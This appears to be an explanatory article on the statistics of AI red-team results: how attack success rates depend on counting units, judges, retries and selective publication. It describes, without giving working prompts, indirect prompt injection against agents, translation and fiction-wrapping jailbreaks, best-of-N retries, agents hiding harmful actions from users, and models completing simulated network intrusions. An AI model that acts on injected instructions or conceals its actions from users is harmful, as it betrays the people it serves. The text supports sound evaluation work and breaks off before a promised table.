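# What a small, selectively published set of red-team results can show about AI safety

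## How a few attacks become a claim about safety

Red teaming is testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) defines it as probing a system methodically, as an adversary would. The people who do this are the red team. In AI, the target is usually a language model or a product built on one, and the attack is usually a written prompt. A successful attack might make the system give dangerous instructions, leak a private record or take an action that nobody authorised.

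A red-team engagement, which OpenAI calls a campaign, is one bounded exercise of this kind. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) found that most exercises on generative AI follow the same four steps. Someone assembles a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, invites them to draw out bad behaviour, and then analyses the findings to fix that behaviour and test future models.

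Developers, security companies and government bodies publish results from red-team exercises, often as evidence that a system is safe or unsafe. The evidence is frequently a handful of engagements that the publisher selected. How well it supports a claim about safety depends on a series of choices that the headline leaves out.

### From war games to chatbots

The term "red teaming" comes from military games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations in which a red team played the Soviet Union.

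Red teaming in computer security is somewhat older than the US National Security Agency work of the 1980s to which Majumdar and colleagues trace it. *Computer Security* (Schell, 1979) describes a US Air Force "tiger team" that logged in as an ordinary user with limited access and tried to reach information it had no right to see. In every evaluation Schell took part in, the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. One target was a General Electric system at the Pentagon whose manufacturer had advertised its security. Another was Multics, a Honeywell system with the best security design the team had seen. Honeywell fixed all the implementation flaws the team reported, but the team broke in again through a flaw the fixes had introduced.

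Schell concluded that "the absence of demonstrated compromise is absolutely not a demonstration of security". His own evidence is also limited, because he described only evaluations he had taken part in and was arguing for a particular remedy, the security kernel. His cases prove that those computers could be broken into, but they are weaker evidence of how many military computers of the time could be.

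Few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then. In October 2023, a US executive order defined red-teaming as organised testing of an AI system "to find flaws and vulnerabilities" and required developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, to share their results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, which the Council adopted in May 2024, requires developers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for harm to disclose their adversarial testing.

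Red teaming changed as it moved from security to AI. A security red team usually attacks an organisation, including its networks and staff, while an AI red team often attacks a single model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming is best understood as a specialised branch of security red teaming, and that AI testers should also examine the parts of a system that are not AI. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported from a workshop on AI testing that the field had no agreed best practices and that it was unclear what "breaking" a model means. A "breach" may therefore mean a stolen customer database in one publication and rude text written by a model in another.

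### Finding a flaw and measuring how common it is

The executive order used the word "find", and red teamers are good at finding failures. They look where they expect trouble and change their approach as they learn. A successful attack is what *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls an "existence proof". It shows that a failure is possible, and the number of attempts it took hardly matters.

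Measurement aims to estimate how often failures happen, and the habits that help someone find failures make those estimates less reliable. A health inspector who goes straight to the dirtiest restaurants in town will find violations and may be doing an excellent job, but the share of visited kitchens with violations is a poor estimate of the share across the town. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that AI red teaming used to yield mostly qualitative findings and now increasingly yields numbers, above all the attack success rate, which is the share of counted attempts judged to have produced the unwanted result.

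The two purposes also differ in what a failed attack means. According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none, and its results are a snapshot under specific conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point and says the outcome depends on conditions such as who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use.

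Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result can be evidence of safety. A long run of independent attempts without a failure is real evidence if an unsafe system would fail often, but it is almost uninformative if such a system would fail very rarely. Readers can therefore calculate how strong the evidence is, provided that the tester reports how many attempts there were and what sort of failure they could have caught.

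### Six links from the attack to the headline

A hypothetical firm sells protection for AI assistants. Over one year it runs 12 red-team engagements, each at a different client company, and publishes reports on three. In all three, the testers got the client's assistant to release confidential data. The firm announces that AI assistants in business are not safe. Because it did not publish the other nine reports, an outsider can't tell whether the testers succeeded at only three of the 12 companies, at all 12, or at some number in between.

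Between the attacks and the announcement lie six links.

1. The population of systems is everything that the claim covers. Often nobody states it. "AI assistants in business" could mean assistants at the firm's own clients or at every company in the world, and readers will tend to assume the broader meaning.

2. The sites are the organisations, deployments or configurations in which engagements take place. They may differ from the population. Companies that hire a red team may already suspect a problem, or may be unusually careful.

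3. The attempts are what the testers do at each site. They cannot reveal what nobody thought to look for. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that a harm missing from a predefined test set is invisible to every attacker who works inside that set, and found a current model whose harmful behaviour surfaced in non-English prompts while English benchmarks missed it.

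4. Scoring is the decision, by a person or a program, that an attempt succeeded. Scorers make mistakes, and they make more of them on some systems than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which automated judges frequently marked one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, as harmful, an error that was rare with other models.

5. The published results are the ones that outsiders get to see. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, mention "select examples" among the things a developer might choose to disclose. With examples alone, a reader loses the denominator, meaning the full number of trials or engagements behind the reported successes. The invented firm's readers see three and have no way to learn of the 12.

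6. The claim is what someone concludes, and it can outrun the result. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and reports rarely compare the model's help with what a motivated person could do using an ordinary web search. "The model produced harmful text" then turns into "the model makes attackers more capable", which nobody tested.

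Doing one step in the inference well does not fix problems in another. If the invented firm made ten times as many attempts at each client and scored every attempt correctly, it would still know little about companies that never hired it. Similarly, no analysis of the three published reports can recover what is in the other nine.

### Samples, estimands and intervals

A sample is the part of a population that someone has observed. The estimand is the quantity one wants to know, and the estimate is the number one calculates from the sample to approximate it. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40 percent on the standard one. Those figures describe the people in the trial, while the estimand is survival among the wider group of patients who would get the treatment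 from their doctors.

One score can be used to estimate several different quantities. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second estimate is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of the larger set. In the invented case, a reader might want to know what share of the 12 clients the team breached, what share of all companies it would breach, or what share real criminals will breach next year. The firm's own files answer the first question. Answering the second requires a representative sample of companies, and answering the third also requires some reason to think that criminals behave like the firm's testers.

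A trial is one independent attempt whose result is counted. Depending on the test, it may be a single prompt, a run of the system or a whole campaign. Attempts are independent if, once the underlying failure rate is fixed, the outcome of one does not help predict the outcome of another, as with coin tosses. Much red teaming does not meet this condition. Kaur gives the example of an expert who sends a hundred probes and bases each one on the result of the last. The expert has run one trial, and counting it as a hundred greatly overstates the evidence. The invented firm has at most 12 trials. It would effectively have fewer if six of its clients had bought the same assistant from the same supplier, because one flaw could then account for six breaches.

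A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for chance variation in the sample. If researchers repeated a valid study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress that the 95% describes the whole series of intervals. It is therefore a mistake to read a single interval as having a 95% chance of containing the true value.

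Small samples give wide confidence intervals. Suppose a firm tested 12 randomly chosen companies and published every result, three of which were breaches. The estimated breach rate is 25 percent, and the standard exact calculation gives an interval from about 5 to 57 percent. With 30 breaches in 120 companies, the estimate is still 25 percent, but the interval narrows to roughly 18 to 34 percent.

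Both calculations assume that nobody chose which results to present based on what they showed. Greenland and colleagues say that every such method relies on this assumption, which often goes unmentioned. The same formula gives an interval for the invented firm's 3 out of 3, but if the firm chose those three because they were breaches, the interval's "95 percent" is meaningless.

### Four claims that need different evidence

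The easiest claim to support is that a system can be broken. One successful attack is enough, provided that others can reproduce it and the conditions are reported honestly. Selective publication does little to weaken this claim, because a real breach shows that the system can be broken whatever the unpublished results contain.

"This is usually broken" is a claim about a rate. Supporting it requires a stated population, test sites that represent that population, and a count of every result, including null results (tests in which no attack succeeded). If "usually" means more than half, the whole confidence interval for the rate should lie above 50 percent. The invented firm's announcement sounds like this claim, but its three reports support only the claim that some assistants can be broken.

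To support the claim that A is safer than B, the success rates for both systems have to measure the same quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing a system that faced one attempt per goal with one that faced hundreds to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. The scoring also has to work equally well on both systems. They construct an example in which attackers succeed half the time against each of two systems, and a judge is 80 percent accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two, it reports average success rates of 46 and 60 percent. A larger sample would only make that false difference look more certain. A comparison can sometimes still be valid when a fault makes the absolute rates wrong, if the fault affects both systems to the same degree.

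The claim that a system is "safe enough" needs the most support. It requires an upper limit on how often the system fails in real use, some idea of the damage when it does, and a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Kaur shows that a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on harm in deployment unless one assumes some link between the test prompts and the prompts that users will send. How strong the evidence must be depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. That is a judgement about consequences, which attack results cannot settle. Developers increasingly make the argument in a safety case, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as a structured argument that a system poses an acceptably low level of risk. Red-team results can be part of a safety case.

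### Who gains from which result

An interested party is anyone who gains from one result rather than another. A developer that sells a model gains from clean results, which help to justify a release and reassure customers, so it is tempted to conclude from "our testers did not break it" that "it is safe enough". Vendors that sell testing or protection gain from alarming results, and many publish their own reports. They are tempted to conclude from "we broke some" that "most can be broken".

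Outside testers help somewhat. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, say that external red teamers strengthen trust by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. But in the arrangement they describe, the company generally sets the initial testing priorities and decides which version of the model the testers see. They also acknowledge that red teamers often have research or business interests, and that early access to a model may give them an unfair advantage. The critics of current practice have commercial ties too. Chouldechova and all of her co-authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI systems, and Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company.

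A publisher's stake in a result does not make the result false. A breach that outsiders can reproduce is equally good evidence whether a rival, a vendor or the developer found it. The publisher's stake matters most in choices that outsiders cannot check, such as which clients to count, when to stop testing or which reports to leave unpublished.

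## What is counted as an attempt and as a success

An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, and whoever reports it chooses what counts as each. Depending on those choices, the same transcripts can produce a rate of under 1 percent or 100 percent.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition held by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which 464 participants attacked 13 AI models. The models worked as agents, which could read files and take actions for a user. Participants planted instructions in material that the agent would read, such as an email. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid this from its user. Participants saw the agent's response to each attempt before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging.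 After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes.

| What goes into the fraction | Rate |
|---|---|
| Successes per attempt, all models | 3.2% |
| Successes per submission, all models | 12.8% |
| Successes per attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Harmful actions that Claude Opus 4.5 took at least once (13 of 37) | 35% |
| Models that failed at least once (13 of 13) | 100% |

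All five figures are correct. In a post for Gray Swan, Dziemian (2026) summed up the data as "No model was immune" and charted the rates for each model. Even the per-attempt rate depends on how attempts are counted. Participants never submitted about three-quarters of their attempts, and all of those count as failures whether or not they worked.

### The unit

The same attempts give different success rates depending on the unit the tester counts. Suppose a tester sends each of 50 harmful requests 100 times and gets exactly one harmful response to each request. The tester has succeeded on 1 percent of responses, on 100 percent of requests, and in one campaign out of one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" sounds like a share of attacks, while published rates usually give the share of goals the attackers reached.

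The list of requests can also include some that do not belong on it. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 "harmful" requests that Chu and colleagues had written to test whether models follow their developers' usage policies. Ten of these concerned political activities, a category in which Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80 percent on two OpenAI models. Only one of the ten clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline, and a model could answer the other two without breaking any rule. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

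### The judge

Reading thousands of responses takes a long time, so testers usually use software to score them. The simplest method searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every response without one as a success. Other methods use a classifier, which is a model trained to label text as harmful, or an LLM judge, which is a general-purpose language model with written grading instructions.

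In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the scoring model.

Wan and colleagues then applied eight scoring methods from this literature to the same outputs. They used two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test set. For one of their two attacks, the first author labelled all 1,040 responses by hand and counted 4.2 percent as successes for Llama-2 and 5.0 percent for Llama-3. The eight methods gave rates from 1.9 to 7.7 percent.

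All eight methods agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, nearly all of them failures. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the human annotator had counted as successes. The cutoff for success also had a large effect. One LLM judge rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6 percent, while counting only 5s, as some papers do, gave 1.3 percent.

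In one comparison, whether Llama-2 or Llama-3 looked safer depended on which tool was used to count successful attacks. A classifier from the HarmBench test suite gave a success rate of 4.4 percent for Llama-2 and 1.9 percent for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5 and 7.7 percent. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3 that the annotator had labelled by hand, mostly ones that produced fake news and fake reviews. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the annotator did not count as successes, and 32 of those were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

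This reversal is real but small. The other six methods put the two models within one percentage point of each other, and the HarmBench gap was not statistically significant once Wan and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Larger differences persisted, with their second attack scoring 58 to 91 points above the first under every method. The experiment also covered only English requests from one test set and two old open models, with a single annotator. It shows that a judge can reverse a small difference, but the effect may be much larger or smaller on current commercial systems.

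Different judges can also give very different success rates for the same attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 96.0 percent of cases according to a phrase search and in 2.7 percent according to an LLM judge. When they read 50 of the responses, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The phrase search counted these as successes because they contained no refusal. Nobody had checked the LLM judge's accuracy in this setting, so 2.7 percent may not be the true figure.

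Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The two equally vulnerable systems scored 46 and 60 percent because the judge's error rates differed between them. On the first, the judge detected 76 percent of real successes and wrongly counted 16 percent of failures as successes. On the second, those rates were 90 and 30 percent.

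False alarms distort the reported success rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose 1 percent of attempts succeed, and the judge catches 90 percent of those successes but also flags 5 percent of harmless responses. The reported success rate is then nearly 6 percent, and more than four in five of the reported successes are false.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four automated judges with 6,642 human labels of model responses, mostly responses to attacks, and found that on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. But the labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This excluded the easy cases, such as plain refusals, so the judges would probably do better on an ordinary mix of responses.

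The definition of success affects the reported rate even if the judge applies it perfectly. In the Gray Swan competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts. The reported attack success rate was 8.5 percent, because in most scenarios an attempt counted as a success only if the agent also concealed what it had done.

### Version and settings

A model's name does not fully specify what the testers attacked. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B and varied only technical details, such as the template that formats a conversation and the model's numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent. It fell to 47 percent when they left out the system message, a block of standing instructions that precedes the conversation.

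The environment a model runs in can matter even more. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, an attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time.

Testers may also choose settings for reasons unrelated to ordinary use. The Gray Swan organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning in most models to treat them all alike. They later replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, and 35 percent worked without reasoning, compared with 30 percent with it. The competition's rates for other models might also have differed somewhat with reasoning on, but one model is little evidence of how much or in which direction.

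### The number of tries and how to combine them

Language models usually answer with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Testers who try repeatedly need a rule for combining the results. Suppose each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success and the tester makes five. The average success rate is 50 percent, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 97 percent, and the chance that all five do is 3 percent. Most papers that allow several tries count an attack as successful if at least one try works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes requiring every try to work, which measures how reliable an attack is.

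The at-least-one figure follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all m of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself m times. The probability of at least one success is whatever remains:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^m.

| Success rate per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 8,000 attempts |
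|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.97% |
| 1% | 1% | 63.4% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 10% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt, but some requests are harder to break than others. Suppose that ten requests out of 100 each succeed on 10 percent of attempts, and that the other 90 never succeed. The average p is 1 percent, and for that value the table gives a 63 percent chance of breaking a request within 100 attempts. In fact, 100 attempts per request will break only about 10 percent of the requests. Whenever requests vary in difficulty, using the average p in the formula overestimates the share that will be broken.

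Real results show the same shortfall. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried five kinds of attack on an agent 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57 percent after one attempt to 80 percent after 25, while the formula predicts almost 100 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface, the reported rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 percent, and the formula again predicts almost 100 percent.

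*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) handles this by giving each request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The share of requests for which every attempt fails then shrinks much more slowly than the simple formula implies, because the hardest requests take many attempts to succeed. Near-duplicate attempts also add less to the chance of success than independent ones would. Attackers who learn from their failures can do better than the formula predicts.

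A judge's errors also accumulate over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge which mistakes 1 percent of harmless responses for successes, independently each time, would report success on 39.5 percent of requests after 50 tries at each, even if every response was harmless.

They also sent Llama 2 50 harmful requests without disguising them. With one try per request, all three of their judges reported a success rate of zero. After 100 tries per request, the rates were 100, 80 and 50 percent, depending on the judge, while one of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated about 42 percent. If that estimate is roughly right, the extra tries exposed many real failures that a single refusal would have hidden, but also produced many false ones.

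Reported success rates can be misleading when used to compare attacks. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that can make up to 10,000 tries per request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false positives.

### "Every system failed"

The at-least-one-failure rate is the share of systems in which at least one attempt succeeded. With 8,000 attempts per system, all three rows of the table round to 100 percent. If 13 systems each had a 0.1 percent chance of failing on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the probability that all 13 would fail at least once would be 99.6 percent. A reader who learns only that every system failed therefore cannot tell systems that fail on 0.1 percent of attempts from systems that fail on 10 percent. The testers could, because they would have seen about eight successes per system in the first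 case and about 800 in the second.

With so many attempts, the Gray Swan result that all 13 models were broken at least once was nearly certain in advance. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate and faced about 12,000 attempts. If the attempts are treated as independent, a model with one-fiftieth of its failure rate would still have had about a 70 percent chance of failing at least once. The result does establish that each of the 13 models can be broken. The per-attempt success rates, which ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent, are the evidence that some models are much harder to break than others.

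A perfectly safe system can also be recorded as failing a test of this kind. If the judge wrongly counts one harmless response in a thousand as a success, 8,000 independent attempts have a 99.97 percent chance of producing at least one false success. A claim that every system failed is therefore weak evidence unless someone has checked the successes by hand.

### An attacker needs only one success

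However, attackers do not care about averages. Someone who can send 8,000 malicious emails at almost no cost, and who needs only one to work, will very probably succeed against a system that fails one time in a thousand. A figure of "0.1 percent" would therefore mislead that system's owner. CAISI uses this argument to support testing with repeated attempts, which it says may give more realistic estimates where attackers can retry cheaply. Dziemian and colleagues likewise warn that even low rates matter when agents process thousands of outside messages a day.

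The reply is right, but it makes the number of attempts part of the claim. A tester who reports an at-least-one rate should state the number of attempts, m, and explain why a real attacker could make that many. Real attackers face several limits. Beyer and colleagues note that a provider can more easily spot and filter many very similar prompts. In the Gray Swan competition, participants could read the whole conversation before attacking and watch how the agent responded, which real attackers often cannot do.

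The right m also depends on whose risk is being measured. The middle column of the table is the relevant one for a company whose assistant receives 100 malicious emails a year. The developer of the underlying model faces the combined attempts of everyone who attacks any product built on it, so the right-hand column may be closer to its position. Neither column measures damage. CAISI's five attacks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom, so the harm from a single success depends heavily on which attack it was.

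*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that testers choose the numbers of attempts before they start and report the success rate at each, along with the rate per attempt. The Opus 4.6 figures come close to this. Without additional safeguards, the attack on the graphical interface succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on one attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. With them, it succeeded 57.1 percent of the time by the 200th. A reader can use the rate that best matches the attacker they are worried about.

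### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for a meaningful comparison: conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Coherence means that the rates estimate comparable quantities. Checking this requires specifying what counts as success, the attackers' goals, access and resources, and how the tester combines repeated tries. Validity means that the estimates are accurate, which they will not be if the judge is biased or the list of requests is badly chosen.

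Their main example is Huang and colleagues' comparison of two attacks on the model Llama 2 13B. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89 percent for their own method and 31 percent for an established one, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

Their method kept the request unchanged and varied the model's settings. It drew eight responses from each of 49 settings, for 392 responses per request. A scoring model then picked the most harmful-looking response, and a judge decided whether that one was a success. The established method refined a prompt over 500 rounds but drew only one response to the final version. So the 89 percent is roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while the 31 percent is the share for which a single response succeeded. If each response to a request had a 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 392 would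 succeed 98 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would give the established method 392 chances too, using the prompts it produced during refinement.

They also reran the experiment to see where the advantage came from. With one response per request, the success rate stayed near 20 percent under almost all settings. With 49 responses per request, it rose as the settings became more random. Added randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from practically zero to a small chance for others, and repeated tries turned those small chances into successes. Most of the method's apparent power therefore came from combining added randomness with many retries.

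Simply repeating a request is a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues, unaltered, 50 times each at a highly random setting. At least one response succeeded for 83 percent of the requests. The best of the 17 specialised attacks that Chu and colleagues had tested on that model reached 88 percent with about as many tries. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the other specialised attacks scored below 60 percent.

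Changing the number of tries can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrites the request with one that wraps it in a fictional story. When rewriting was allowed up to 25 responses per request and the story only one, rewriting had a success rate of 64 percent and the story 32 percent. When each was allowed at most five, the story had a success rate of 66 percent and rewriting 16 percent. In the second comparison, they also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could make from five to one, so the experiment cannot show how much of the change came from the number of responses alone.

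## What a small number of trials can establish

A few trials provide only limited evidence, even when the tester counts attempts sensibly. The figures below assume that the trials are independent, the judge makes no mistakes and the tester reports every result. Real engagements often don't meet all of these assumptions, and their evidence is then weaker than the figures indicate.

### When no attack succeeds

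Suppose a tester attacks a system n times and every attempt fails. The observed success rate is zero, but the true rate, p, may be higher. As with repeated tries, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

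If the true rate were above this bound, the tester would have had more than a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same bound for small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect.

The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, when p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The approximation is accurate with more than about 30 trials but too high with very few.

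| Trials, none successful | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |

A system that gives in to 60 percent of attacks could still resist three in a row. Even a system that resisted all 520 requests in AdvBench could have a failure rate of one in 175. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995.

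Ten failed attacks are compatible with any true success rate from zero to 26 percent, so the upper bound is not an estimate of that rate. Drug regulators use the rule of three to set an upper bound on the risk of side effects that did not appear in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some of those side effects look more common than they are.

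A few trials with no failures can be useful if the failure rate they need to beat is high. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31 percent of patients at one common dose. If seven patients also take a treatment meant to protect their hearing, and none of them loses it, doctors can be 90 percent confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31 percent. Seven unsuccessful attacks on an AI system would be similarly informative if a third of attacks on its predecessor had succeeded, but they would be nearly useless to an owner who needs a failure rate below one in a thousand.

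The formula also works in reverse, giving a 95% lower bound on the success rate of 0.05^(1/n) if all n attacks succeed. After three breaches in three attempts, the lower bound is about 37 percent, and it takes five in a row to raise it above half. So if the invented security firm had tested only three companies, picked at random, and broken into all three, it could not have claimed with 95% confidence that most companies are vulnerable.

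### Three successes in ten runs

Most small samples contain some successes and some failures. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, and that it did so in 3 of 10 runs.

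The estimated completion rate is 30 percent, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. At the lower end, the model would have had a 2.5 percent chance of completing three or more runs, and at the upper end, the same chance of completing three or fewer. The result shows that Mythos Preview could complete this attack, but not whether it would usually succeed.

Small samples are even less useful for ranking similar models. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compared those three completions by Mythos Preview with two in ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With five completions in total, a gap of one was the smallest possible. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, GPT-5.5 would have needed nine completions in ten to differ significantly from Mythos Preview at the usual 5 percent level.

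Later results on the same network varied considerably. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports three completions in ten attempts for GPT-5.5 and six in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version's score is twice the original's, but its interval runs from 26 to 88 percent and overlaps heavily with the original's. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least this large would occur about 37 percent of the time.

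Testers can learn more from ten runs by recording how far each one got as well as whether it succeeded. Mythos Preview completed three of its ten runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, completed none. That difference is not statistically significant. But Mythos Preview finished an average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6 an average of 16, and these averages include progress made in unfinished runs.

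Since the April result, AISI has built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 finished runs for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate above 78 percent under those test conditions.

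An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Three failures would have been enough to distinguish it clearly from a model that succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, so a small sample is adequate when the difference is this large.

### Possibility and frequency

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a demonstrated success as a lower bound on capability, because the system can do at least that much. A failure doesn't set an upper bound, because the system might succeed with a different prompt, a better tool or a larger budget.

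In April, Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a second simulated network in AISI's tests, which focused on the technology that runs industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office-computing parts of the network. The newer version of Mythos Preview then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs. The April failure was therefore not a limit on every version of Mythos Preview, though the later result does not prove that the April version could have completed the network.

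AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Performance was still improving at the cap, and AISI expected it to continue improving with more tokens. A completion rate of 30 percent therefore applies only to that budget, and an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

Kaur quantifies how strongly a reproduced breach shows that a failure is possible. If a procedure has a 1 percent chance of reporting a reproduced failure in a system that cannot fail that way, a system that can is up to 100 times more likely to produce such a report. When the failure is rare, a clean record barely helps to distinguish the two systems, since both would probably produce one.

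### When a clean record is the stronger evidence

Kaur shows that one failure does not always outweigh a clean record when the question is how often a system fails. Kaur uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying the odds someone gave a hypothesis before the test by this ratio gives the odds they should give it afterwards.

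Kaur compares two hypotheses about a system. If it is unsafe, it fails at a rate p. If its risk is acceptable, it fails at a lower rate, rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The probability of a clean record over n trials is (1 − p)^n for the unsafe system and (1 − rp)^n for the acceptable one, so the likelihood ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n.

A value near 1 means the result is almost no evidence either way. With 520 trials, p = 1 percent and r = one half, Λ₀ is about 0.07. A clean record is then about 14 times as likely if the system is acceptable as if it is not. Someone who began with even odds should put the probability that it is acceptable at about 93 percent. With p = 0.1 percent, Λ₀ is 0.77, and the same clean record hardly changes the odds.

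Now suppose that exactly one of the n trials produces a failure. That failure is 1/r times more likely from the unsafe system, but the other n − 1 trials are still evidence for the acceptable one. The likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^(n − 1).

Kaur calculated both ratios for 520 trials with r = 1/2. The table converts Kaur's results from bits, a logarithmic unit, into plain factors.

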